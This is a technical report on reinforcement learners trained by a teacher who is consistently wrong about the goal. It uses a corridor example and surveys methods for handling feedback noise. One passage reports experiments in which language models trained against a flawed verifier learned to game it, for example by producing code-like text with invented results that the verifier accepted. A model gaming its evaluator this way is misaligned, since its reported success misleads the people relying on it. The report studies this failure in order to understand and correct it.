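# Learning from a teacher who is wrong about the goal: how reinforcement learners get trapped and how they recover

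## The learner, the task reward and the mistaken teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, from rewards it receives as it acts. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a teacher, usually a person but sometimes another program or a sensor, that signals which of the learner's attempts were good. The teacher is meant to speed up learning, because rewards are often rare. A robot learning to grasp a cup, for example, may earn nothing until its gripper first closes on one. Feedback after every move can spare the learner many blind attempts.

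Much of the research on teachers' mistakes concerns slips, such as a lapse of attention, a noisy channel or a wrong button press. A harder case is a teacher who has misunderstood the goal and so consistently and confidently praises behaviour that leads to the wrong place. The true goal is the outcome the learner is meant to achieve, and the distractor goal is the outcome the teacher mistakenly endorses. The literature seems to have no settled name for the latter, so this report uses "distractor goal" for convenience. The teacher endorses it because of a systematic misconception, a single persistent false belief that makes all the teacher's errors consistent with each other.

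### A corridor with two ends

In a small example, a learner moves along a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 7. It starts each attempt at position 2 and can step left or right, losing 1 point per move. It earns 5 points for reaching position 0, the distractor, and 20 for reaching position 7, the true goal. An attempt ends when the learner reaches either of these positions or has made 20 moves. Going straight left takes two moves and earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, while going straight right takes five moves and earns 20 − 5 = 15.

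The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, here the eight positions, and A is the set of actions, left and right. T gives the probability of reaching each possible next state after an action; in the corridor, a move always succeeds. R is the reward for taking an action in a state. An ordinary move earns −1, the step from position 1 into position 0 earns −1 + 5 = 4, and the step from 6 into 7 earns −1 + 20 = 19. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. In the corridor it is 1, so they count equally. One attempt is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. These rewards are called task reward because they come directly from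 the environment rather than through a teacher.

A policy is the learner's rule of behaviour: for each state, the probability of each action. "Always left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". Two quantities measure what a policy is worth. The state value V(s) is the return that the learner can expect from state s onward if it follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a), usually called the Q-value, is the return that it can expect if it first takes action a and only then follows the policy:

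Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the best policy in the corridor, always right, the Q-value of moving right from position 2 is 15. The Q-value of moving left is 13, because the learner pays one point for the stray step and another for the step back. Now take the policy "always left". Its value at position 2 is 3, and the Q-value of a step to the right is only 1: the learner pays for a step out and a step back, and then collects its 5 points as before. A Q-value depends on what the learner will do afterwards. To a learner in the habit of going left, a single step right looks like a small waste, although the far end of the corridor pays four times as much.

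The learner starts without any of these numbers. Q-learning, a standard way to find them, keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action and corrects an entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. If every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the learner goes left twice, the first step lowers the estimate for "left from 2" to −0.5, because the step loses a point and the estimates at the next position are still 0. The second step raises "left from 1" to 2. If the learner repeats the trip, "left from 2" rises to 0.25 and "left from 1" to 3. The reward at the end of the corridor spreads back towards the start, one position at a time. The 20 points at position 7 would have to spread back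 through five entries of the table, which cannot begin until the learner has reached that position.

A learner therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best. Under the ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Under the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where a higher "temperature" τ spreads its choices more evenly.

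### What a teacher's comment might mean

Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. Action advice recommends an action before the learner takes it, while evaluative feedback judges the action just taken as good or bad. The difference matters when the teacher may be wrong. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz chose feedback because a robot would follow bad advice the first time it received it, whereas it can compare feedback with the reward it received before using that feedback.

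The teacher in the corridor gives evaluative feedback and believes that the task is to reach position 0. It praises every move left and criticises every move right, at every position and in every episode, so all of its feedback would be correct if position 0 were the goal.

How the learner should use these comments depends on what it takes them to mean. The oldest approach, reward shaping, is to turn praise and criticism into numbers and add them to the task reward, R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the human's contribution. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates such additive methods from those that replace the reward and those that guide the learner without changing the reward. Three well-known methods, TAMER, Advise and COACH, are based on different interpretations of what a comment is.

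*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduces TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for learning from a human trainer's feedback. After each comment, the learner compares the trainer's number with the number it had predicted for that state and action, and corrects its model, Ĥ, in proportion to the difference. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, Ĥ(s, a). It does not add up future approval the way Q-learning adds up future reward, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered the long run before commenting. They also deliberately remove the task reward, R, from the MDP, so that the trainer alone determines which policy is best. In the corridor, the learner therefore ignores both the 5 points and the 20 points.

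Knox and Stone also found that a TAMER learner often needs no separate rule for exploring, because a good trainer keeps criticising an unwanted action until another action scores higher in the learner's model. They add that this fails where the trainer is unaware of an action or does not know its value. The corridor teacher never criticises a step left, so a TAMER learner that has once stepped left from a position has no reason to try anything else there. In a later paper, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone tried eight ways of using Ĥ and the task reward together, including reward shaping with a weight on Ĥ that shrinks over time.

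Advise drops the idea that feedback is a reward at all. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), read "right" or "wrong" as a label on the action just taken, a claim about whether that action is the best one in that state. Policy shaping, the approach that they named, uses the teacher's signal to change which actions the learner tries and leaves the reward unchanged. The designer has to supply one number, the consistency parameter C, which is the assumed probability that a single piece of feedback is correct. Let d be the number of positive labels minus the number of negative labels for one action in one state. The probability that the action is a good one is then

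C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

In Advise, the designer fixes C in advance. C is one form of trust, the learner's estimate of how reliable the teacher is. With C at 0.8, one positive label gives a probability of 0.8 that an action is optimal, three positive labels give 64/65, or about 0.985, and three negative labels give 1/65. With C at 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the labels, which Griffith and colleagues point out is the same as using no feedback. With C below 0.5, positive labels make an action less likely to be judged optimal.

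The learner also has probabilities of its own, which it derives from its Q-values. Advise multiplies the two for each action and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

P(a) = P_q(a) P_c(a) / Σ P_q(b) P_c(b)

Here P_q comes from the learner's experience, P_c comes from the labels, and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose that experience gives a learner at position 2 probabilities of 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, and that the corridor teacher has commented three times on each action. The labels then give 64/65 for left and 1/65 for right, and the normalised product gives left a probability of about 0.88. Griffith and colleagues used a stricter formula, which assumes that each state has only one best action, so criticism of right also counts as evidence for left. With that formula, the same six labels favour left by 4,096 to one, compared with 64 to one under the simpler formula.

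Griffith and colleagues use C to account for noise in the channel. They assume that the human "knows the right answer" and that noise garbles some of the labels on their way to the learner. Under that assumption, the learner should end up choosing the best action with certainty, so long as C differs from 0.5 and labels keep coming. Their tests kept to the assumption by simulating a teacher from a hand-made table of the best action in every state of two small video games. Errors that stem from a false belief about the goal accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the same calculation makes the learner increasingly certain about the wrong action.

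COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on an observation about how people teach. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. The researchers had programmed the dog to behave badly, tolerably or well in the first two episodes, depending on the group, and tolerably in the third for every group. The groups rated the same first step of the third episode differently. On a scale from −50 to 50, the mean rating was 9.8 among people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had watched a tolerable one and −10.8 among those who had watched a good one. People seem to have rated the step by whether it improved on the dog's usual behaviour.

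In reinforcement learning, the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than what the learner does on average in that state. A COACH learner treats each comment as an estimate of the advantage. It adjusts its policy directly, making the action just taken more probable after praise and less probable after criticism, and stronger comments cause larger changes. If trainers do supply the advantage, the procedure converges, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

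The corridor shows how much that qualification can matter. For a learner that always goes left, a step right from position 2 has a Q-value of 1 against a state value of 3, and so an advantage of −2. Even a teacher who had the true goal in mind would criticise that step if it reported advantages faithfully. Unlike the trainers that MacGlashan and colleagues observed, the corridor teacher also keeps praising at full strength long after the learner complies. A more realistic mistaken teacher would gradually stop giving feedback, because an action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it. That would not help the learner, because a COACH learner that receives no feedback leaves its policy unchanged.

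*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) places Advise among the methods that treat feedback as reward, an interpretation its inventors rejected, and TAMER among those that treat it as value. The disagreement matters little here, because neither these two methods nor COACH allows for a teacher who is sincere and attentive but wrong about the goal. TAMER assumes that the trainer understands the measure of performance, Advise that the human knows the right action, and COACH that the trainer has the target policy in mind.

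### Correct feedback and given feedback

To reason about such a teacher one needs a way to write down the error. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues supply it with the Imperfect Feedback MDP, a tuple (S, A, T, R, F\*, F, γ). Five of its parts are those of an ordinary MDP. F\*(s, a) is the correct feedback, meaning the feedback that would lead a learner to the best policy for the reward R, with better actions receiving higher marks. F(s, a) is the feedback that the teacher in fact gives. A corruption function Γ links them:

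F(s, a) = Γ(F\*(s, a))

In the corridor, the correct feedback is +1 for every move right and −1 for every move left. The teacher gives the reverse, so Γ is a change of sign. The feedback is wrong for every move, yet it still contains plenty of information about the task. A learner that knew Γ could use it to recover the correct feedback in full, but this learner does not know Γ.

Most misconceptions would be less uniform than that. If the distractor were moved to position 4 and the true goal stayed at 7, a teacher with the same sort of false belief would be right to praise moves to the right from positions 0 to 3 and wrong to praise moves to the left from 5 and 6, so the teacher's errors would depend on the learner's position. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues build their argument on this kind of dependence. Their examples include a camera that loses sight of objects beyond a certain range,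 a person who does not understand a robot arm's joint limits and so gives bad feedback only near those limits, and a human teacher who is confused about the task's goal.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues assume that R is correct because earlier work by Everitt, Krakovna and others on corrupted reward signals had shown that a learner with a bad signal and no further information cannot tell which behaviour anyone wants. They also prefer a sparse reward, one that is positive only at goal states, because people find such rewards easy to write down. The corridor's reward is correct in that it ranks position 7 above position 0, but it departs from the sparse design by also giving 5 points at the distractor. A learner that follows the teacher therefore ends up with a small positive total, which makes the teacher seem right.

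The experiments resemble the corridor less than the framework does. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested their algorithm, REPaIR, which estimates where feedback is unreliable, on a simulated task of placing objects into two bins. They randomly picked the states in which the teacher would be right, varying the share from none to all in steps of 20 per cent. The setting with no correct states is closest to the corridor because its teacher is always wrong, but even that teacher does not steer the learner towards a particular rival goal.

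More recent work simulates mistakes in a similar way. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) studies robots that learn from a teacher's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Its "mistaken" teacher is otherwise perfect, but the program reverses each choice independently with a probability of 0.1 or 0.15. According to the paper, such reversals produce labels "that no reward function can explain". The corridor teacher's labels, by contrast, all fit a very simple reward function, with a prize at position 0 and nothing anywhere else, so a learner that looks for contradictions among them will not find any.

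The corridor raises three questions. The first is how a learner that could earn 15 points becomes trapped earning 3. A learner is trapped when it keeps pursuing the distractor goal and no longer gathers the experience that would correct it, so the answer has to explain both why it pursues the wrong goal and why it stops gathering that experience. The second is whether the learner can escape at all, given what it can observe. The reward of 20 at one end of the corridor is evidence that the teacher's comments alone do not provide. The third is how the learner can recover, meaning return to a policy that is good for the true goal, whether the teacher has stopped by then or is still praising every step to the left.

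## Telling a misconception from random error

Reinforcement learners can recover from a lot of wrong feedback if the errors are scattered, and many methods rely on this. The corridor teacher's errors, however, all point the same way. Other kinds of error fall between these two cases, and each needs a different correction.

### Four mistaken teachers

Imagine four people who take turns to teach in the corridor, where position 7 is the true goal.

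The careless teacher knows the goal but presses the wrong button one time in ten. These random slips make the teacher's labels disagree with each other. A learner that steps right from position 3 ten times will be praised about nine times and criticized about once, and it will find a similar mixture everywhere else.

The mirror teacher also knows the goal, but it watches the far end of the corridor in a mirror and confuses left with right there. Its labels are always wrong at positions 5 and 6 and always correct elsewhere, so repeating a move from the same position gets the same label each time. The error shows up when a learner follows the feedback. The learner goes right as far as position 5, turns back, and moves back and forth between 4 and 5 until its 20 moves run out, without reaching the goal.

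The door teacher is wrong about how the world works, believing that a locked door separates positions 4 and 5. If it did, the best a learner starting at position 2 could do would be to collect the 5 points at position 0. The teacher therefore praises steps left from positions 1 through 4 and steps right from 5 and 6. These labels are consistent with each other and would be correct if the door existed. But the belief also implies that a step right from position 4 will fail, which the learner can test by trying it. A teacher who sees the step succeed may immediately change their mind.

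The original corridor teacher is wrong about the goal, but this error doesn't give it false expectations about where any move leads. If the learner walks all the way to position 7, the teacher sees exactly what happened and criticises every step. The 20 points of task reward are the only evidence that the teacher is wrong.

The table shows how each teacher labels a step to the right from each position, with + for praise and − for criticism. Steps to the left receive the opposite label.

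| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Careless (the slips move about) | + | + | − | + | + | + |
| Mirror | + | + | + | + | − | − |
| Door | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| Wrong goal | − | − | − | − | − | − |

The pattern does not always reveal the cause. The last two rows agree from position 1 to position 4, and a learner that starts at position 2 and obeys either teacher never reaches position 5, where they first differ. A false goal can also look like a local fault. If the teacher thought the goal was position 4, the labels would match the mirror row at every position except 4.

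Of these errors, only the slips are random in the technical sense. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, the programs that mark a language model's answers during training. It defines a verifier's errors as random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question and on what the model wrote. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can shift as the learner changes its behaviour. For example, the mirror teacher makes no errors while the learner stays below position 5, so an early measurement of its error rate would be badly misleading.

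### What ten agreeing labels are worth

Suppose the learner knows the goal is either position 0 or position 7 and initially considers them equally likely. With the consistency parameter C at 0.9, praise for a step left has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is position 0 and 0.1 if it is position 7, so one such label multiplies the odds on position 0 by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If errors are independent, each further label favouring left multiplies the odds by 9 again, and n such labels give odds of 9^n to 1. Ten labels give 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

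Now add a 5 per cent chance that the teacher has the wrong one of the two goals in mind throughout. The teacher still slips one time in ten, whichever goal that is. A run of n labels favouring left can then arise in two ways under each hypothesis, from a teacher with the right goal or from one with the wrong goal:

If the goal is position 0: 0.95 × 0.9^n + 0.05 × 0.1^n

If the goal is position 7: 0.95 × 0.1^n + 0.05 × 0.9^n

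Dividing the first expression by the second, and cancelling 0.1^n, gives the odds on position 0:

(0.95 × 9^n + 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 9^n)

One label gives odds of about 6.1 to 1, two give 15.4 and three give 18.5. As n grows, the terms with 9^n dominate, and the odds approach but never exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19. Ten labels bring them within a millionth of that limit. In general, if m is the probability of a misconception, the odds cannot rise above (1 − m)/m. The labels are evidence of what the teacher believes, and after three or four of them the learner has little left to learn about that. Further labels don't help the learner determine whether the belief is true.

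Measuring the accuracy of single labels would not reveal the problem. With the figures above, the probability that a label is correct is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Suppose a designer measured that rate across many teachers, set C to 0.86 and treated the labels as independent. The designer would calculate odds of (0.86/0.14)^10, or more than 76 million to 1, when the evidence supports only 19 to 1.

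The difference is greatest when the learner has other evidence. Suppose that this evidence favours position 7 by 100 to 1. If the learner treats errors as independent, ten labels for position 0 shift the odds to about 35 million to 1 in favour of position 0. If it allows for the 5 per cent chance of a shared error, the odds on position 7 stay above about 5 to 1, however many labels it sees.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) concede in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a person who has misjudged an action in some state once may be more likely to misjudge it again, but they keep the independence assumption as an approximation. Their caveat concerns repeated judgements of one action in one state, whereas a false belief about the goal links errors across every state in the task.

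### Where noise correction stops

Researchers usually test their methods on simulated teachers with a standard set of faults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) is typical and adapts five teachers from B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers published in 2021. One makes probabilistic choices, one gives more weight to later moments, one flips labels by accident, one skips uninformative questions, and one declares similar stretches of behaviour equal, but none has the wrong goal.

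The simplest defence is to collect more feedback and follow the majority, but this works only while most labels are right. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) measured the effect of wrong labels using a simulated teacher that gave feedback on every move, with errors drawn afresh each time. In 1,000 maze sessions at each error rate, 99 per cent of learners with feedback alone learned the task within 393 steps when all the feedback was correct, 871 when 10 per cent was wrong and 5,681 when 30 per cent was wrong. Learning failed at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information.

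When 50 per cent of the feedback was wrong, learners that combined feedback and gestures with a correct task reward failed in 809 of 1,000 maze sessions, although learners with the reward alone solved the maze in every session. The teacher gave feedback on every step, and Najar and colleagues observed that this feedback dominated the reward even when it was always correct.

The learner tolerated error rates of up to about 30 per cent in the gestures themselves. The experiments used only random errors, and a consistent error might do less harm. If a teacher in the corridor always pointed left, a learner that judged its moves by the task reward could learn that the gesture means "go right", but it would have to reach position 7 first.

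Work on language models generalises the 50 per cent threshold with a quantity J, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this work, theory predicts that under random errors a model improves at a rate that scales with J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. When experimenters reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85 per cent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, although J was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. The corridor teacher accepts every wrong move and no right one, so its J is −1.

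A second defence is to tell the learner how reliable its teacher is. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extend Advise to tasks with so many states that the learner rarely receives two comments in the same one. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping (DPS), replaces the count of labels with a neural network that estimates y, the probability that an action is optimal. Given C, the probability of praise is

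yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

and the probability of criticism is one minus that. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it has received more probable. With C at 0.75, even an action that is certainly bad has a 25 per cent chance of praise, so one stray compliment changes the estimate only modestly. Like Advise, DPS multiplies the result by the learner's own action probabilities, which here come from a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. It also squeezes the feedback network's estimates towards 0.5 over time, so the teacher's influence fades.

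Wei and colleagues tested DPS on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The teacher was a trained network. The program flipped its labels at random, and the researchers set C to the true rate. They compared DPS with DQN-TAMER, which combines TAMER's predictions of feedback with a DQN but has no setting for the teacher's reliability. The table gives the area under each reward curve in millions. "Tuned" means the best of ten settings, and "untuned" means the average of 100 random ones. A DQN without a teacher had an area of 13.5.

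| Correct feedback | DPS, tuned | DQN-TAMER, tuned | DPS, untuned | DQN-TAMER, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| 75% | 15.6 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| 60% | 14.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.7 |

The clearest evidence that modelling reliability helps is the tuned comparison at 75 per cent, where DPS beat DQN-TAMER by 14 per cent. The pairwise difference was significant, although the overall test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). At 60 per cent, the two methods did not differ significantly, tuned or untuned. Untuned DPS scored slightly but not significantly below the DQN with no teacher, while untuned DQN-TAMER scored significantly below it.

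All of this assumes that the designer knows C. The right value of C in the corridor is 0, and a designer who knew that would already know the teacher had the wrong goal. If the teacher's mistaken goal were position 4, no single value of C would fit every position.

A learner can also try to identify individual bad labels. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) does this for a learner that has no task reward. It first trains a classifier on a small set of correct labels to predict what the teacher should say about an action. As new feedback arrives, it ranks the labels by how well they fit the classifier's predictions, keeps the best-fitting ones, and flips the worst-fitting ones. It then uses both groups to train the policy and update the classifier. The share of labels it keeps is one minus the error rate, which the designer must know beforehand.

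With 30 per cent of labels flipped at random, CANDERE-COACH learned all three test tasks: balancing a pole, fetching a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. At 40 per cent it still beat Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, but its landings scored below the threshold for success. In the pole task, the classifier needed only about 25 to 40 correct labels to start. When the starting labels were noisy, the method still worked with 10 or 20 per cent of them wrong, but began to do worse at 30. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH learned to balance the pole without a filter, though slowly, even when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

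This filter would harm a learner taught by the corridor teacher. If the teacher supplies the starting labels, the classifier learns that left is good, and every later label in favour of left fits perfectly. If the teacher also slips one time in ten, those slips are the only correct labels the learner receives, and the filter would pick them out and flip them.

A more recent approach measures the error rates directly. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, train programs that operate a desktop computer. A vision-language model looks at the final screenshot and reports success (1) or failure (0). If it misses a fraction e₊ of true successes and wrongly accepts a fraction e₋ of failures, the corrected reward is

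(verdict − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With e₊ at 0.1 and e₋ at 0.2, a verdict of success becomes a reward of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a verdict of failure becomes about −0.29. The average reward is then exactly 1 for real successes and exactly 0 for real failures. Across three benchmarks, training on the corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained program and 5.1 points over training on the raw verdicts.

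The denominator is J again, and the method requires it to be positive. More importantly, the method needs a set of tasks with recorded true outcomes, because the error rates come from comparing the evaluator's verdicts with those outcomes. Whoever records the outcomes has to know the real goal. If they shared the evaluator's misconception, the evaluator would appear accurate.

### When the errors have a pattern

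Two of the 2026 papers test errors that depend on what the learner does. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates teachers who compare two stretches of a robot's behaviour and tend to err on particular kinds of pair, such as those that look alike or those that differ greatly in the forces at the joints. The paper tests RIME, a leading method for filtering out uniformly random errors, with between 10 and 40 per cent of the labels wrong. In some settings RIME did significantly worse than it had with uniform errors, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. For a simulated walking robot, however, errors tied to joint forces were easier to filter than random ones.

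Egashira and colleagues studied an error closer to a distractor goal. They trained language models on sums with decimals and altered the verifier so that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before working that was mostly sound, and their accuracy levelled off below what clean training achieved. When the word was "python", they learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Random verifier errors, made on 20 or 50 per cent of either the right or the wrong answers, only delayed learning.

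The error rate did not predict the damage. A verifier could cause total collapse even if it accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the models learned to produce the answers that it wrongly accepted. The damage depended on whether the rewarded habit was easy to learn and interfered with the task. Walking left in the corridor meets both conditions, and the corridor teacher is harsher than the altered verifier, which still accepted correct answers. But the experiments used automatic verifiers and did not measure how often people make mistakes of this kind.

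### How people teach

Human feedback differs from the simulated feedback in ways that can look like error even when the teacher understands the task. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. The trainers sent rewards between −1 and 1 and could attach a reward to a particular object. The instructions called these rewards feedback, but many trainers used them to guide what Sophie did next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. A learner that applied such a reward to its last action would credit the wrong action, even though the trainer understood the task.

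On average, 69.8 per cent of the same trainers' rewards were positive, and most trainers gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. They also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they saw that the feedback was working. A single fixed C cannot represent a habitually lenient teacher, whose praise is weaker evidence than their criticism.

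Cederborg and colleagues compared human teachers with a simulated one. Their 26 participants watched videos of Pac-Man and marked moves as correct or bad, and a policy-shaping learner used the marks with C set to 0.7. The simulated teacher marked the same moves by comparing them with one policy that always won. On one board, learners averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On the other board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

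People did better than the simulated teacher because they accepted several ways of winning, while it criticised good moves that its own policy would not have made. This is a small systematic error in a teacher that researchers would normally treat as flawless. Participants were also silent about 30 per cent of the time, and the learner did better when it treated silence as approval, even with data from people who had been told that silence would count as criticism. The researchers caution that the moves in the videos were better than random, so any rule that leaned towards approval would have helped.

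In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers praised or criticised the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. A consistent teacher could therefore praise a mediocre action while it was an improvement and criticise it later in training. A learner that pooled those labels would find that they conflicted and wrongly conclude that the teacher was careless. It could tell these reversals from random slips by their timing, since slips occur at any stage, while the reversals follow a change in the learner's behaviour.

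None of these three studies measured how often teachers mistake the goal. The experimenters told the dog trainers where the dog should go and the kitchen trainers what Sophie should make, and Pac-Man's rules set the goal. Thomaz and colleagues also paid participants according to how much of the cake the robot finished by itself, which gave them a strong reason to keep the right goal in mind. The 5 per cent chance of a misconception in the calculation above is therefore only an illustration.

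## How the learner gets trapped at the wrong goal

The corridor learner could earn 15 points but ends up earning 3. The teacher's labels can cause this by changing which route scores highest. They can also leave the better route scoring highest but make the learner very unlikely to try it. In a third kind of trap, the labels reward the learner for walking back and forth, so it doesn't settle at either end of the corridor. A cure for one of these traps can make another worse, so it matters which one has occurred.

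### When the labels outweigh the reward

Under reward shaping, the learner adds the teacher's labels to the task reward. Suppose praise adds h points and criticism subtracts h. The two steps left to the distractor now total 3 + 2h points, and the five steps right total 15 − 5h. The distractor therefore gives the higher total once h exceeds 12/7, or about 1.71. At h = 1, going right is still better, with 10 points against 5. At h = 2, going left is better, with 7 points against 5.

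The learner maximises the sum that its designer gave it, and the best policy for that sum leads to position 0, so the learner has not made a mistake. More exploration would not help. Even a learner that reached position 7 in every second episode would correctly learn that going left earns more, because the 20 points are reduced by the criticism it receives on the way.

The threshold also depends on where the learner starts. From position s, the learner goes left once h exceeds (8 + 2s)/7, which rises from 10/7 at position 1 to 20/7 at position 6. At h = 2, a learner starting at position 4, 5 or 6 still walks to the true goal, so a designer who tested it only from those positions would not see the problem.

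The teacher may not know how large h is. In the experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. They learned from the instructions that pressing faster made the signal stronger, but not what each press was worth. With that interface, a corridor teacher who pressed twice per move instead of once would unknowingly raise h from 1 to 2 and tip the balance.

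Consistent feedback makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 actor-critic method that used human feedback of +0.5 or −0.5 as its reward. It learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and poorer ones when it was not. In tests with simulated teachers, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that the consistency of feedback, meaning its agreement with the right behaviour, affected final performance much more than its frequency. The corridor teacher's feedback is consistent only with itself, but that is enough to make the wrong reward as easy to learn as the right one.

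### When the learner stops trying the other way

Policy shaping leaves the reward alone, so going right remains the best policy. The labels change what the learner tries. Take an Advise learner with C at 0.9 and equal Q-values everywhere, and suppose that the teacher has labelled each action once at each position. The learner now steps left with a probability of 0.9 and right with a probability of 0.1. Without the labels it would toss a coin at each step and reach position 7 before position 0 in 2 attempts out of 7. With them, the chance is

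(9² − 1) / (9⁷ − 1) = 80 / 4,782,968

or about 1 in 60,000, ignoring the limit of 20 moves. Under Griffith and colleagues' stricter formula, the odds at each position are 81 to 1, and the chance falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion.

Experience can outweigh the labels, but only up to a point. Let g be the amount by which the Q-value of right exceeds that of left. Under the softmax rule, the learner's own odds in favour of right are e^(g/τ) to 1, where τ is the exploration temperature. If the teacher has given n wrong labels to each action, the labels favour left by 9^n to 1. The learner prefers right only if

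g > nτ ln 9 ≈ 2.2nτ

For a learner that knows the corridor perfectly, g is 2 at every position from 2 to 6. At a temperature of 1, one wrong label on each action is enough to make this learner step left more often than right. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes ten wrong labels on each action. Because the gap between the Q-values is fixed while labels keep accumulating, a teacher who keeps giving wrong labels eventually makes even this learner step left more often.

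If the feedback never contradicts itself, a learner might lose even the small chance of moving right. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that an agent with consistent feedback could eliminate the actions that the human marks as wrong. In the corridor, the learner would rule out each step to the right after a single criticism of it.

The labels do this damage because the designer has set C, the trainer's assumed consistency, too high. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested policy shaping on a small Pac-Man board with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A learner that estimated each trainer's consistency did clearly better than one that assumed 0.8 for everyone. However, these trainers made random errors, and none was teaching a rival goal.

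### Advice that points to the wrong door

The simulated adviser in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) is closer to the corridor teacher. The learner moves through a grid of 29 by 27 cells, divided into five rooms with doors one cell wide. It starts in the top left corner, earns 100 points for reaching the bottom right, loses 0.1 points per cell and has 500 steps. The best route takes 54 steps and scores 94.6. At each decision the learner picks one of four doors or the goal as its next destination, and the adviser may tell it which to pick. Wrong advice always names the same door, which leads to the middle left room and away from the direct path.

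The wrong advice therefore has one fixed target, as a distractor goal does, which makes the experiment's design a good one for testing a distractor. Plisnier and colleagues define the probability that a piece of advice is right, but they do not report how performance changes with it, so we cannot tell how much wrong-door advice a learner can withstand. Their results instead compare forms of teaching. With a 5 per cent chance of advice at each decision, or about 1,000 interventions in 1,000 episodes, the learner performed better early on. A learner that instead received human-style rewards of 0 or −5, equally often, did no better at first than one without a teacher.

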